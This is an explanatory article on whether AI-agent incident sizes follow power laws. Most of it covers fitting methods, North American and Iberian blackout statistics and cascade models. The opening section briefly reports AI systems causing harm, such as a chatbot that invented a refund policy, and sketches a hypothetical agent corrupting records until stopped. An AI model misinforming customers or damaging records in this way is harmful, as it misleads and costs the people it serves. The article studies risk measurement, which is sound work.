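# Do incidents from widely deployed AI agents follow power-law size distributions?

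## What a power-law size distribution is, and what the size of an AI incident could mean

An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions through tools, such as running code, sending messages or changing records, with limited human direction. An incident is an event in which an AI system caused harm or nearly did. A size distribution describes how often incidents of each size occur. In a power-law distribution, events become rarer by a constant factor with each tenfold increase in size. Researchers have fitted power laws to the sizes of earthquakes, wars and electrical blackouts. Whether incidents from widely deployed AI agents also follow one is an open question.

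The distribution of incident sizes determines which incidents cause most of the harm. If sizes cluster around a typical value, ordinary incidents make up most of the total, and a few years of records give a fair idea of how much harm to expect in the next few. If the distribution has a heavy tail, meaning that large sizes become rare more slowly than they would under an exponential distribution, a handful of incidents can account for most of the harm. A decade without a very large incident is then weak evidence that the next decade will also be without one.

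*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026), a report on insurance for AI agents, warns that agent losses could become heavy-tailed if little effort goes into controlling extreme risks. It cites a rise in the worst cases, from an Air Canada chatbot that invented a refund policy in 2022 to a 2025 lawsuit in which a Minnesota solar company blamed Google's AI search feature for tens of millions of dollars in lost contracts. These cases are weak evidence about a distribution, and the chatbot and search feature are barely agents. The largest loss would also tend to grow as incidents accumulated, even if the distribution stayed the same, because a larger sample is more likely to include an extreme loss.

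### How fast large sizes become rare

The basic quantity is the probability of exceeding a size, P(X > x). If 3 incidents in 100 cost more than a million dollars, the estimate of P(X > $1 million) is 0.03. Under a power law,

P(X > x) = (x / x_min)^(−alpha), for x at or above x_min.

The threshold, x_min, is the smallest size at which the power law holds. Sizes below it may follow any pattern. The tail exponent, alpha, sets how quickly events become rarer as size increases, so a smaller alpha means a heavier tail. Events ten times as large are ten times as rare when alpha is 1, a hundred times as rare when it is 2, and only about three times as rare when it is 0.5.

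Papers differ in which exponent they quote. *Infinite-mean models in risk management* (Chen and Wang, 2024) uses the tail exponent just defined. Physicists more often quote the exponent of the probability density, which is larger by one, so a published exponent of 2.5 may mean an alpha of 1.5.

Two alternatives to the pure power law are the lognormal and the truncated power law. In a lognormal distribution, the logarithm of size follows a bell curve, and over a limited range the distribution can look like a power law. A truncated power law follows a power law over a middle range, then falls off faster near an upper limit. Suppose one in ten incidents above the threshold exceeds ten times the threshold. A power law with alpha at 1 fits that fact, but so do an exponential curve and a lognormal whose median is at the threshold and whose natural logarithm has a standard deviation of 1.4. The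 truncated version in the table multiplies the power law by an exponential factor that starts to have a noticeable effect at around a hundred times the threshold.

| Distribution | Over 10 times the threshold | Over 100 times | Over 1,000 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power law, alpha = 1 | 1 in 10 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 1,000 |
| Truncated power law | 1 in 11 | 1 in 270 | 1 in 22 million |
| Lognormal | 1 in 10 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1.2 million |
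| Exponential | 1 in 10 | 1 in 100 billion | 1 in 10^111 |

The power law and the lognormal give about the same probability for an event ten times the threshold, but an event 1,000 times the threshold is over a thousand times more likely under the power law. However, the larger event is rarer under the truncated power law than under the lognormal, and a pure power law with an alpha of 2 gives it a probability of 1 in a million, close to the lognormal's figure. Someone planning for the worst case therefore needs to know alpha and the upper limit as well as the distribution family.

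### Infinite averages and real ceilings

An unbounded power law has an infinite mean when alpha is 1 or below, and an infinite variance when alpha is 2 or below. Any actual list of incidents has a finite average, even if the underlying distribution has an infinite mean. Newman, in *Power laws, Pareto distributions and Zipf's law*, explains an infinite mean through repeated sampling. Most samples have modest means, but occasionally one has an enormous mean. The average of past incidents is then a poor guide to the average of future ones. When only the variance is infinite, the mean is finite, but the usual margin of error around it does not apply because the standard central limit theorem requires a finite variance.

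Alpha also determines how much of the total comes from the largest events. Newman's formula, rewritten in terms of the tail exponent, gives the largest fraction P of events a share P^((alpha − 1)/alpha) of the total when alpha exceeds 1. *Complex systems approach to natural language* (2024) calculates that the 80/20 rule corresponds to an alpha of about 1.16. At that value, the top 1 percent of incidents would account for about 53 percent of the harm, compared with 22 percent at an alpha of 1.5 and 10 percent at 2. When alpha is below 1, the share of even the top 1 percent approaches 100 percent as the number of events grows. The size of the largest event also grows with the number of events, n, roughly as n^(1/alpha). With alpha at 0.5, ten times as many incidents would make the largest one about a hundred times as large.

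One objection to infinite-mean models is that real losses are finite, because a firm can lose only what it has and there is only so much money in the world. Chen and Wang answer that these models often fit the observed range better than the alternatives do. They collect estimates of alpha between 0.6 and 0.7 for losses from nuclear accidents, about 0.85 for the cost of fighting wildfires in Alberta, and between 0.6 and 1.5 for earthquake losses. A ceiling on losses makes the mean finite but also largely determines its value. If a power law with an alpha of 0.5 is truncated at M times the threshold, its mean is exactly √M times the threshold. Raising the ceiling from 10,000 to 1,000,000 times the threshold therefore raises the mean from 100 to 1,000 times the threshold. An average loss calculated from such a model depends on a guess about the largest possible loss, which may never have been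 observed.

### Fitting a power law to data

*Power-law distributions in empirical data* (Clauset, Shalizi and Newman, 2007) describes the standard procedure for fitting a power law. A made-up data set of five incidents, with sizes 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16, can illustrate the arithmetic but is far too small for a real fit.

The analyst first tries each observed size as the threshold, discards everything below it, and estimates alpha from the n events that remain. The estimate is the maximum-likelihood value, the alpha under which the observed sizes would have been most probable:

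alpha = n / [ln(x_1/x_min) + ln(x_2/x_min) + … + ln(x_n/x_min)].

With the threshold at 1, the logarithms add up to 6.93, and 5 divided by 6.93 gives an alpha of about 0.72. The standard error is roughly alpha divided by the square root of n, which is 0.32 here.

The analyst chooses the threshold whose fitted curve has the smallest Kolmogorov-Smirnov distance, which is the largest gap between the observed and fitted probabilities that an event is at least a given size. With the threshold at 1, the largest gap in the toy data is at size 4. Three of the five events, or 60 percent, are at least that size, while the fitted curve predicts 37 percent, so the distance is 0.23. The distance rises to 0.25 with the threshold at 2 and 0.33 with it at 4, so the analyst keeps the threshold at 1. This choice affects whether the fitted distribution has a finite mean. Alpha would be 0.96 with the threshold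 at 2 and 1.44 with it at 4, and only the last fit has a finite mean.

If we add a single event of size 1,000 and keep the threshold at 1, the logarithms add up to 13.84 and alpha falls to about 0.43. Because the record is so short, this one event raises the estimated probability of an incident larger than 1,000 from about 1 in 146 to 1 in 20.

The third step tests whether a power law is plausible. The analyst generates many artificial data sets from the fitted curve and fits a new power law to each. The p-value is the fraction of artificial sets that lie further from their own fits than the real data lie from theirs. Clauset and colleagues reject the power law when the p-value is 0.1 or less, and they recommend about 2,500 artificial sets to estimate it to two decimal places. A high p-value means only that the test did not reject the power law, which is more likely when data are scarce.

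A fourth step compares the power law with other candidate distributions. A likelihood-ratio test compares how probable the observed sizes are under each of two distributions, and checks whether the difference is too large to be chance. One merit of the test is that its result can be inconclusive. Clauset and colleagues point out that the choice of distribution matters most when someone extrapolates to large, rare events, because two curves that fit the data equally well can differ enormously beyond it.

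Later work has found weaknesses in the threshold rule. Drees, Janßen and colleagues (2018), in *On a minimum distance procedure for threshold selection in tail analysis*, showed that for independent data it tends to set the threshold too high, which discards usable events. On data from a perfect power law, the typical error in alpha was about 37 percent larger than it needed to be, and the customary 95 percent interval missed the true value more than 8 percent of the time. Wang (2026), in *Automatic Threshold Selection Leaves Finite-Degree Bias in Network Power-Law Fits*, examined a version of the rule on whole-number data, where many observations tie at the threshold. The data were 3,440 lists of how many links each node in a network has. In about 10 percent of the fits, alpha could fall above or below 2 depending on how many of the tied observations were kept. Counts of people or computers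 are also whole numbers, so a claim that their variance is finite could depend on the same choice.

Researchers have not agreed on a replacement. Belzile and Davison (2026), in *Choosing the Threshold in Extreme Value Analysis*, review more than 40 ways of setting a threshold. All of them face the same trade-off, because a high threshold leaves few events and a low one lets ordinary events shape a curve meant for extremes. Belzile and Davison want at least 20 or so events above the threshold. Clauset and colleagues suggest about 50 for a reliable alpha, and they needed around 1,000 to recover the threshold in a deliberately difficult test. *Power Laws Associated with Self-Organized Criticality* (2025) notes that Newman's paper and the one by Clauset and colleagues, which he co-wrote, share eleven phenomena but appear to treat the fitting range and the estimator differently.

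### Why a straight line is weak evidence

Taking logarithms of both sides turns the power-law formula into a straight line with slope −alpha. For a long time, researchers therefore plotted sizes and frequencies on logarithmic axes and concluded that the data followed a power law if the plot looked straight. A true power law does look roughly straight on these axes, but so do many other distributions. Clauset and colleagues drew 100 values each from a power law, a lognormal and an exponential distribution, all above a common threshold, and all three samples looked roughly straight. At that sample size, their goodness-of-fit test could not rule out a power law for any of the three.

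The lognormal in the table shows how this happens. Between one and ten times the threshold, its average slope matches an alpha of 1. Over the next factor of ten it matches an alpha of 2, and over the one after that, about 3. A data set that covers only one factor of ten cannot show this steepening.

Fitting a line through the points with ordinary regression introduces further error. Newman generated a million values with a true alpha of 1.5, and a least-squares fit to their histogram gave 1.26, with a stated error of only 0.02. In *Problems with Fitting to the Power-Law Distribution*, Goldstein, Morris and Yen also found that such graphical fits are biased and that maximum likelihood is far more robust.

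Maximum likelihood also has a weakness, because it returns an alpha for any data, whether or not they follow a power law. *Fitting and goodness-of-fit test of non-truncated and truncated power-law distributions* (2012) shows that, for a given threshold, the formula uses only the geometric mean of the sizes. Five incidents all of size 4 would therefore give the same alpha as the toy data, 0.72, despite having no tail. This is why the tests in the third and fourth steps matter. Many published power laws never went through them. According to Physics World, Michael Stumpf and Mason Porter argued in *Science* that much of the field rests on poor statistics.

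### Choosing what to measure

All of this assumes a number for each incident. For AI agents there are several candidates, and each has its problems.

- **Money lost** allows comparison across very different harms, but lawsuits take years to settle and firms have reasons to keep losses private.
- **People affected** gives a clean count that treats a wrong refund and a death alike.
- **Systems damaged or entered** often leaves a trace in logs. A test machine and a hospital's records server each count as one.
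- **Duration** depends on knowing when a fault began, which investigators may have to reconstruct.
- **Number of agents involved** is peculiar to this field, and it describes the cause more than the harm. A thousand agents may do nothing of consequence while one deletes a database.

Severity grades cannot replace a numerical measure of size. *Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids* (2026) treats the grades in MIT's incident data as ordinal, meaning they rank harms but do not measure how many times worse one is than another.

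The choice of size measure can determine whether incidents have a heavy-tailed distribution. Suppose an agent corrupts records until somebody stops it. People catch such faults at a constant rate, after one hour on average, and the number of corrupted records starts at one and doubles every half hour. The durations then follow an exponential distribution, which is not heavy-tailed. Only about 1 incident in 1,100 lasts longer than seven hours, but by then the agent has corrupted 16,384 records. Measured in records, the same incidents follow a power law with an alpha of about 0.72 and an infinite mean. Newman describes this mechanism, which William Reed and Barry Hughes proposed for populations that grow exponentially and die out at random times.

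In this example, alpha equals the doubling time divided by the product of 0.69 and the average time to detection. If people caught the fault in half an hour on average instead of an hour, alpha would double to 1.44 and the mean would become finite. If the damage grew by a fixed number of records per minute, neither measure would have a heavy tail. The example is invented, and real growth stops when there is nothing left to corrupt, which truncates the power law. That limit depends on exposure, which is whatever a failure could affect, such as a firm's assets or a service's users.

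Converting one measure of size into another can also change alpha. If repair costs grew with the square of the number of damaged systems, an alpha of 2 for systems would become an alpha of 1 for costs, and the average cost would be infinite. Switching from dollars to euros does not change alpha, because it multiplies every size by the same factor.

An incident's size also depends on what counts as one incident. If a faulty update to a shared model breaks agents at 1,000 firms on the same morning, that is a common-mode failure, in which one fault affects many users at once because they share a component. One database might record a single incident affecting 1,000 firms, far out in the tail, while another might record 1,000 incidents affecting one firm each, so that its distribution has no tail. Neither entry is wrong, but the difference would matter a good deal to an insurer covering all 1,000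 firms. Recording the failure as 1,000 incidents would also make the fit less reliable, because the fitting procedure treats each incident as an independent draw.

Counting near misses as incidents helps in learning how agents fail, but a near miss has no realised loss, and a size of zero has no logarithm to put into the formula. Under the OECD's definition, which *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) adopts, an event is an "incident" only if it led to harm and a "hazard" if it plausibly could have. *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) catalogued 487 agent-related events disclosed from 2022 through 2026. In 336 of them an agent built on generative AI had itself acted, and 81 of those involved realised harm. Kumar and colleagues caution that this 24 percent share reflects what the registry collects and is little guide to the risk of deploying agents. Even if all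 81 had reliable loss figures, the sample would be smaller than the 100 values with which Clauset and colleagues could not tell a power law from an exponential.

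## The sizes of North American blackouts, 1984 to 2006

Electrical blackouts have a legal reporting requirement, a physical unit of size and more than two decades of records, all of which AI incidents lack. From 1984 to 2006 the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which oversees the reliability of the continent's transmission grid, kept a list of large disturbances. Several research groups have analysed the list, and all found a heavy tail. *North American blackout time series statistics and implications for blackout risk* (Carreras, Newman and Dobson, 2016) gives the fullest set of exponents. Its co-author David Newman is not the Newman whose review of power laws was mentioned earlier.

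### What utilities reported, and what they got wrong

US rules required a report when a single incident cut off at least 300 megawatts (MW) of firm demand for more than 15 minutes. They also required reports of deliberate cuts of 100 MW or more under an emergency policy, and of any outage that left more than 50,000 customers without power for an hour or longer. A customer is a metered account, so a flat and a factory each count as one.

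*Large Blackouts in North America* (Hines, Apt and Talukdar, 2009) estimates that NERC's list contains about 4 percent of the interruptions that US customers experience. Nearly all the rest start on local distribution lines, which the list mostly leaves out.

Carreras and colleagues measure a blackout's size by load shed (the demand cut off, in MW) and by the number of customers disconnected. They checked the largest western blackouts against NERC's annual reports and an engineering account of one of them, because several parties had to file the original reports soon after each event. Four entries turned out to be far too small.

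| Date of western blackout | Load shed in the database | Corrected load shed |
|---|---|---|
| 17 January 1994 | 4,235 MW | 7,500 MW |
| 14 December 1994 | 5,020 MW | 9,336 MW |
| 2 July 1996 | 2,500 MW | 11,850 MW |
| 10 August 1996 | 0 MW | 30,390 MW |

The database listed the largest western blackout in 22 years with a size of zero. Hines and colleagues, who worked from the same list, put it at 12,500 MW. The other three blackouts are missing from their table of the 15 largest, although their corrected sizes would place all three in it. Hines adds in the errata to *Large Blackouts in North America* that the ice storm of 1998 is also missing, because NERC recorded no size for it. Such errors matter more when the data are heavy-tailed.

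### Exponents on both sides of 1

Hines and colleagues merged reports of the same event (six covered the August 2003 blackout in the north-east) and dropped events that interrupted nobody or had no recorded size. That left 547 blackouts. Where a record gave only megawatts or only customers, they estimated the other at about 300 customers per MW. They also scaled every blackout to the demand and population of the year 2000, so a 300 MW blackout in 1984 counts as 498 MW. Clauset and colleagues instead used customer counts from 1984 to 2002, which leaves out the August 2003 blackout. They report a density exponent of 2.3, equivalent to an alpha of 1.3.

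| Analysis | Measure and region | Threshold | Events in the tail | Alpha | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carreras and colleagues | Load shed, North America | 850 MW | 123 of 512 | 1.16 ± 0.10 | 0.45 |
| | Load shed, West | 260 MW | 102 of 185 | 0.98 ± 0.10 | 0.68 |
| | Load shed, East | 245 MW | 204 of 307 | 0.82 ± 0.06 | 0.04 |
| | Customers, North America | 90,000 | 252 of 467 | 0.82 ± 0.05 | 0.59 |
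| | Customers, West | 82,000 | 70 of 138 | 0.92 ± 0.11 | 0.99 |
| | Customers, East | 110,000 | 153 of 314 | 0.84 ± 0.07 | 0.37 |
| Hines and colleagues | Load shed, North America | 1,012 MW | about 120 | 1.2 ± 0.1 | 0.84 |
| | Customers, North America | 291,000 | – | 1.14 | 0.84 |
| Clauset and colleagues | Customers, United States | 230,000 | 59 of 211 | 1.3 ± 0.3 | 0.62 |

These nine estimates are not independent, because they draw on much the same blackouts. All the fits except the one for eastern load shed pass the goodness-of-fit test, with p-values above 0.1. Patchy reporting may explain that poor fit better than a shortage of large blackouts, the explanation Carreras and colleagues give. A shortage of data usually makes a bad fit harder to detect, and the eastern tail has more events than either of the other two load-shed fits. The eastern fit also starts at 245 MW, below the 300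 MW level at which most reports became compulsory. The western fit starts almost as low and passes, but it has half as many events, so a misfit would be harder to detect.

The estimates fall on both sides of 1, the boundary between a finite and an infinite mean for an unbounded power law. The margins in the table are single standard errors, so the first two load-shed estimates are compatible with 1. The continent-wide count of customers gives the clearest evidence for a lower value, because its estimate of 0.82 is more than three standard errors below 1 and the fit is good. But Hines and colleagues get 1.14 for the same quantity, largely because they start the fit at 291,000 customers instead of 90,000.

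They show the effect of the threshold directly by refitting their own data at different thresholds. For load shed, alpha is 0.90 with the threshold at 300 MW, 0.97 at 500 MW and about 1.2 at 1,000 MW. For customers, it rises from 0.71 at 50,000 to 0.89 at 100,000 and about 1.1 at 291,000. The same effect appears in the table from Carreras and colleagues, where the load-shed fit for the whole continent starts at a size more than three times larger than the fits for the East and the West, and has a higher alpha than either. That higher alpha would be odd if all three fits started at the same size.

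A true power law has the same alpha wherever the fit begins, so the recorded blackout sizes don't follow a single power law across the whole range. Missing reports of small blackouts could explain this, since they would flatten the lower end of the curve without changing the tail. A lognormal, or a power law nearing its upper limit, would also steepen gradually. With either distribution, the largest blackouts would be rarer than the fitted line implies.

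The statistical comparisons cannot distinguish between these possibilities. When Clauset and colleagues compared the power law with a lognormal, the likelihood ratio slightly favoured the lognormal, but the difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.68). A truncated power law did no better or worse. The test could not firmly rule out even an exponential for the blackouts, which was true of only three of their 24 data sets. They rate the support for a power law as "moderate".

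Hines and colleagues are more confident and see virtually no chance that the sizes come from an exponential process. They compare the sizes with the Weibull distribution, which includes the exponential as a special case. The best-fitting Weibull curves have a shape parameter of about 0.6, where 1 would be an exponential, so they already have heavy tails. With the threshold at about 1,000 MW, the Weibull also passes their test (p = 0.19). The comparison is therefore good evidence for a heavy tail but much weaker evidence for a power law.

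Uncertainty in alpha matters to planners because small changes in it greatly alter the estimated size of rare blackouts. Hines and colleagues calculate a "100-year blackout", the size that has a 1 percent chance of being exceeded in any year. With 5.3 blackouts above 1,000 MW a year and an alpha of 1.2, that size is 186,000 MW, roughly a quarter of the continental United States' peak demand of 681,000 MW in 2000. Lowering alpha to 1.15 raises it to 233,000 MW. The same formula gives 527,000 MW at an alpha of 1 and more than a million at 0.9. Because the last figure exceeds peak demand, an alpha that low cannot hold for the largest sizes, however well it fits the observed range.

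### Why average blackout size is unstable

Since no blackout can be larger than the grid, the true mean size is finite. Carreras and colleagues asked how long an observer would need to learn it. They took the 111 western blackouts of at least 100 MW, about five a year, and fitted a curve to their sizes. From that curve they generated 200,000 artificial blackouts, equivalent to 40,000 years of operation. These had a mean of about 1,500 MW and a standard deviation of about 4,500 MW.

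With five blackouts in a year, the standard deviation of the annual average is 4,500 divided by the square root of 5, or about 2,000 MW, which is larger than the mean. The average is below 1,000 MW in two years out of three, because no very large blackout occurred, and exceeds 3,000 MW in about one year in ten. It is within 500 MW of the true mean in only 15 percent of years. A ten-year average falls within that range 53 percent of the time, and a 50-year average still has a typical error of about 280 MW.

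The real instability is probably worse, because the artificial blackouts could hardly exceed the 30,390 MW of August 1996 and the method assumes that the grid did not change in 22 years. For example, the four corrected entries together add about 47,000 MW to the western record. Spread over the 111 blackouts, that is about 430 MW each, more than a quarter of the estimated mean.

Hines and colleagues find an average size of 3,700 MW among 122 blackouts above 1,000 MW across the whole continent, with a 95 percent interval from 2,900 to 5,500 MW. Their fitted power law gives an average of 4,400 MW if blackout size is capped at 700,000 MW, and 6,000 MW without the cap.

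Carreras and colleagues therefore advise against using mean blackout size or conditional value at risk, a common risk measure that averages the worst losses. They would rather publish the whole distribution of blackout sizes. They also criticise the practice of leaving the largest events out of annual reliability indices, which keeps the index steady by removing much of the risk it should measure. They suggest tracking how many further line outages each outage causes on average, because that number has no heavy tail and a large utility can estimate it from one year of data.

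*Logarithmic resilience risk metrics that address the huge variations in blackout cost* (2025) offers a different remedy. It fits a power-law tail to the cost of outages at US utilities and averages the logarithm of the cost instead of the cost itself. The logarithm of a power-law quantity follows an exponential distribution, so its average stabilizes quickly as events accumulate, for any alpha. With alpha at 1 and a known threshold, 111 events would be enough to estimate the typical large cost to within about 10 percent. However, the average logarithm is of little use to an insurer estimating the total bill, which still depends on the rare largest events.

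### Medium blackouts against large ones

About 74 percent of western blackouts above 100 MW were smaller than 1,000 MW. Carreras and colleagues call these medium blackouts and the other 26 percent large, and estimate which group has the higher risk, defined as probability times cost.

The paper assumes that cost is proportional to the energy customers went without, which is load shed multiplied by duration. In its data, larger blackouts tend to last longer, with duration growing at least as fast as the square root of load shed, so the paper takes cost to grow as load shed to the power of 1.5. It repeats the estimate with cost proportional to load shed, and again after adding one imaginary blackout of 150,000 MW, roughly the size of a total failure of the western grid. The risk figures are in arbitrary units, so only their ratios are meaningful.

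| Cost exponent | Largest blackout included | Medium blackouts | Large blackouts | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 30,390 MW (observed) | 60 | 700 | 12 |
| 1.0 | 30,390 MW (observed) | 3 | 8 | 2.7 |
| 1.5 | 150,000 MW (imaginary) | 60 | 3,300 | 55 |
| 1.0 | 150,000 MW (imaginary) | 3 | 16 | 5.3 |

Large blackouts carry more risk than medium ones in every row, by a factor of 3 to 55. The ratio varies because, under a power law, each tenfold band of sizes contributes 10^(gamma − alpha) times as much expected cost as the band below it, where gamma is the cost exponent. With alpha at 0.98 and gamma at 1.5, each band contributes about 3.3 times as much as the one below, so the total depends mainly on the largest sizes. With the same alpha and gamma at 1, the bands contribute almost equally. If alpha were 1.2 over the whole range and gamma were 1, each band would contribute about 37 percent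 less than the one below, and large blackouts would carry roughly the same risk as medium ones.

Researchers disagree about the value of gamma. Hines and colleagues found almost exactly zero correlation between size and duration in 223 blackouts above 300 MW, so they treat cost as proportional to load shed. Carreras and colleagues supplemented NERC's durations from public sources. In their best fit, duration grows with the 0.69 power of load shed, but they used 0.5 to be cautious. Neither group puts much trust in the duration records, because utilities restore power in stages and many reports give only a final time or none. Both calculations also leave out indirect costs, which can be very large in a long, widespread blackout.

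Hines and colleagues also tested whether the durations of these blackouts follow a power law. The power law failed the test, with a p-value of 0.001, while a Weibull curve fitted well. The conclusion about the tail therefore depends on whether the blackouts are measured in hours or megawatts.

An interconnection is a grid whose generators all run in step. Neither the eastern nor the western interconnection failed completely between 1984 and 2006, and Carreras and colleagues cannot tell whether such a failure is close to impossible or just too rare to have happened yet. A single complete failure would multiply the estimated risk of large blackouts by two to five.

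### When blackouts happen

Knowing the size of a blackout helps little in predicting when it will occur. Carreras and colleagues found that the gaps between blackouts fit a process in which blackouts start at random, at a rate that changes slowly over the years. Their fit implies an average gap of about 29 to 67 days in the West and about 8 to 62 days in the East. Rafał Weron and Ingve Simonsen had argued from the same record that the triggers were not random. Carreras and colleagues reply that this conclusion came from assuming a constant rate.

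Random timing makes return periods easy to misread. Judging by the western data, a blackout above 10,000 MW happens every 11 years on average, but if these blackouts occur at random, more than half the gaps between them will be shorter than 8 years. The 11-year average is also based on only two blackouts, which happened 39 days apart in July and August 1996.

The Hurst exponent measures long memory in the blackout record. A value of 0.5 means no memory, and higher values mean that large blackouts make further large ones somewhat more likely, even after long delays. *Evidence for Self-Organized Criticality in a Time Series of Electric Power System Blackouts* (Carreras, Newman and colleagues, 2004) reports values near 0.6 for 427 blackouts between 1984 and 1998. With the longer record, the East still gives 0.60 for load shed and 0.62 for customers, but the West gives 0.46 and 0.53. The memory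 is therefore weak in the East and doubtful in the West. These results are compatible with a grid that drifts towards a critical point, where failures just sustain themselves, but they are weak evidence for it.

Weather triggered about half of the 427 blackouts, and hurricanes and ice storms vary hugely in size, which could explain the heavy tail. But when Carreras and colleagues removed the weather-triggered blackouts, the distribution of sizes kept the same shape and the Hurst exponents barely changed. Weather still matters among the largest blackouts. Of the 15 largest listed by Hines and colleagues, ten began with a hurricane, ice storm or other bad weather, and only five are labelled as cascades. A hurricane that brings down lines across several states at once is more like a common-mode failure than a chain reaction, and a record of sizes alone does not distinguish the two. City sizes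 could also explain the heavy tail without any cascades.

### Later data

Lecture slides from Texas A&M University (2025) describe the NERC list as dated, partly because researchers' access to such information has changed. Newer records exist, but they measure different things.

*Revisiting and modeling power-law distributions in empirical outage data of power systems* (2023) cites fits to seven years of European outages, with exponents of 1.7 for unserved energy and 2.1 for power. These appear to be density exponents, like the North American ones the paper quotes beside them. If so, alpha is about 0.7 for energy and 1.1 for power, so again whether the mean is finite depends on the measure.

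*Measuring outage resilience in a distribution system with the number of outages in large events* (2026) counts the separate outages in each large event in a local distribution system and finds a tail that is roughly straight on logarithmic axes. This is weak evidence for a power law, but it suggests that very uneven event sizes also occur outside the high-voltage grid.

EAGLE-I, a data set gathered automatically from the web, has the widest recent coverage of outages in the United States. According to *Extracting resilience events from utility outage data based on overlapping times and locations* (2025), it covers almost every county from 2014 to 2025 but samples the number of customers without power only every 15 minutes. It does not list individual blackouts, so an analyst has to decide what counts as one event, as with AI incidents. Here that means grouping interruptions that overlap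 in time and place, and different grouping rules will produce different sizes.

### The Iberian blackout of April 2025

On 28 April 2025, the power systems of mainland Spain and Portugal failed completely. *28 April 2025 Blackout*, a summary by ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators, calls it the most severe blackout in Europe in over 20 years. According to the trade publication Digital Substation, the official final report puts the lost load at 25,638 MW in Spain and 5,900 MW in Portugal, or about 31,500 MW in total. That is slightly more than was lost in the western American blackout of August 1996 and about half of the 61,800 MW that IEEE Spectrum's *Blackout Threat Unmitigated a Decade After the Northeast Went Dark* gives for the blackout of August 2003.

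ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report 28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2026) traces the blackout to high voltage in south-western Spain. The collapse started with a small loss at 12:32:57, when overvoltage protection tripped a transformer in the Granada region and disconnected 355 MW of generation. Nineteen seconds later another 727 MW disconnected in Badajoz, and a second after that 928 MW disconnected across five provinces. *Blackout in Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025* (Gouverneur, 2025) puts the total loss by 12:33:18, including many small generators, at 2,500 MW. The generators had been absorbing reactive power, which holds voltage down, so each disconnection raised the voltage and tripped more of them. By 12:33:21 the lines to France and Morocco had disconnected.

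Automatic load shedding started but could not stop a collapse caused by excess voltage. Only about 58 percent of Spain's equipment for lowering the voltage was connected at 12:32. Operators switched it by hand and had no time to connect the rest. The investigators found no single root cause.

The North American curve from Carreras and colleagues, with alpha at 1.16 above 850 MW, predicts a blackout of at least 31,500 MW about once every 12 years. The 22-year record has one blackout that large and another just below that size, so the Iberian blackout would not look unusual there. However, it cannot be used to test the curve, since it happened on a different grid and attracts attention because it was large.

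The August 1996 blackout cut off about a fifth of the largest load the western grid could lose, while the Iberian blackout cut off the entire load. Agora Energiewende reports that demand in mainland Spain was 25,200 MW three minutes before the blackout, close to the amount that Spain then lost. The size of the blackout therefore depended on how much power people were using at lunchtime on a spring Monday, and the same failure at an hour of higher demand would have counted as a larger event.

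## Models of power grids operated near their limits

The Iberian blackout was a cascade, a chain of failures in which each failure makes others more likely. Its failures spread through rising voltage. In the best-known models of cascading blackouts, failures spread because other lines must carry the power that a failed line carried. Ian Dobson, Benjamin Carreras, Vickie Lynch and David Newman developed two of these models, CASCADE and OPA, to explain the heavy tail in blackout sizes. In their view, growing demand and economic pressure keep the grid near a critical point, the level of loading at which each failure causes about one more on average and cascades of every size occur.

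### How a failed line overloads others

Suppose five identical lines connect a power station to a city, and each can carry 100 MW. If each carries 70 MW and one fails, the other four carry 87.5 MW each and nothing more happens. If each carries 85 MW, the same fault leaves the other four with 106 MW each, so protective equipment disconnects them and the city loses its supply. A single fault has this effect whenever the lines carry more than 80 MW each.

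*Complex systems analysis of series of blackouts* (Dobson, Carreras and colleagues, 2007) describes the messier behavior of real grids. When a line disconnects, power flows change throughout the network, so the next failure may be far away. If the grid is heavily loaded, the failed line leaves more power to reroute, the remaining lines have less spare capacity, and operators have fewer options. The failure also causes a larger electrical disturbance, which is more likely to expose hidden faults in nearby protective equipment.

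Utilities plan for the most likely first failures, so a large blackout tends to consist of rare failures that nobody anticipated. Investigators can take months to work out the order in which those failures happened.

### Average load and cascade size in CASCADE

CASCADE models a power grid as identical components, each with a random starting load. A disturbance adds a little load to every component. Any component pushed over its limit fails, and each failure adds a fixed amount of load to all the others. The process repeats until no more components fail. The model leaves out the network, the circuit physics and the timing of events.

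Dobson and colleagues give an example with 1,000 components, each of which fails at a load of 1. Starting loads are spread evenly between an adjustable minimum and 1. The initial disturbance adds 0.0004 to every load, and so does each failure.

The propagation rate, r, is the average number of further failures that one failure directly causes. Early in a cascade, r is 1,000 × 0.0004 / w, or 0.4/w, where w is the width of the range of starting loads. Raising the minimum load narrows this range and puts more components just below the limit. Raising the average load from 0.6 to 0.8 in this way halves w from 0.8 to 0.4 and doubles r from 0.5 to 1.

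| Average load | r | Chance that nothing fails | Chance that at least 100 fail | Average number of failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.5 | 61% | less than 1 in a billion | 1 |
| 0.8 | 1 | 37% | 8% | 39 |
| 0.9 | 2 | 14% | 80% | 800 |

The averages and the two smaller chances of at least 100 failures follow from the model's formula, and the other percentages come from the paper. The initial disturbance is the same in every row. Raising the average load from 0.6 to 0.7 doubles the average number of failures, from 1 to 2, but raising it from 0.7 to 0.8 multiplies that number by about 20.

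The shape of the distribution changes with load too. At a load of 0.6, the tail is roughly exponential. At 0.8, the critical point, it follows a power law over a range of sizes, with an alpha of about 0.4. At 0.9, either a few components fail or all 1,000 do, with nothing in between. Incident sizes in a system well above its critical point therefore do not follow a power law.

### The branching process and its arithmetic

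With many components that each affect the others only slightly, a simpler model called a branching process gives nearly the same results. Each failure independently causes a random number of further failures, with an average of r. If a single failure starts the cascade and these numbers follow a Poisson distribution, the usual distribution for counts of independent rare events, the total number of failures S, including the first, follows the Borel distribution:

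P(S = s) = e^(−rs) (rs)^(s−1) / s!

*Complex Systems Analysis of Series of Blackouts* (Dobson, Carreras and colleagues, 2004) gives a more general formula in which the number of initial failures is also random. The CASCADE example nearly matches the Borel distribution if the disturbance is counted as the first failure, since the disturbance adds as much load as a failure does. For instance, when r is 0.5, the probability that the cascade stops at s = 1 is e^(−0.5), or 61 percent, as in the table.

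The mean is easy to derive. One failure causes r others on average, those cause r², and so on, so the average total is 1 + r + r² + …, which equals 1/(1 − r) when r is below 1. For larger cascades, the Borel formula is close to

P(S = s) ≈ s^(−1.5) e^(−s/c) / (r√(2π)), where c = 1/(r − 1 − ln r).

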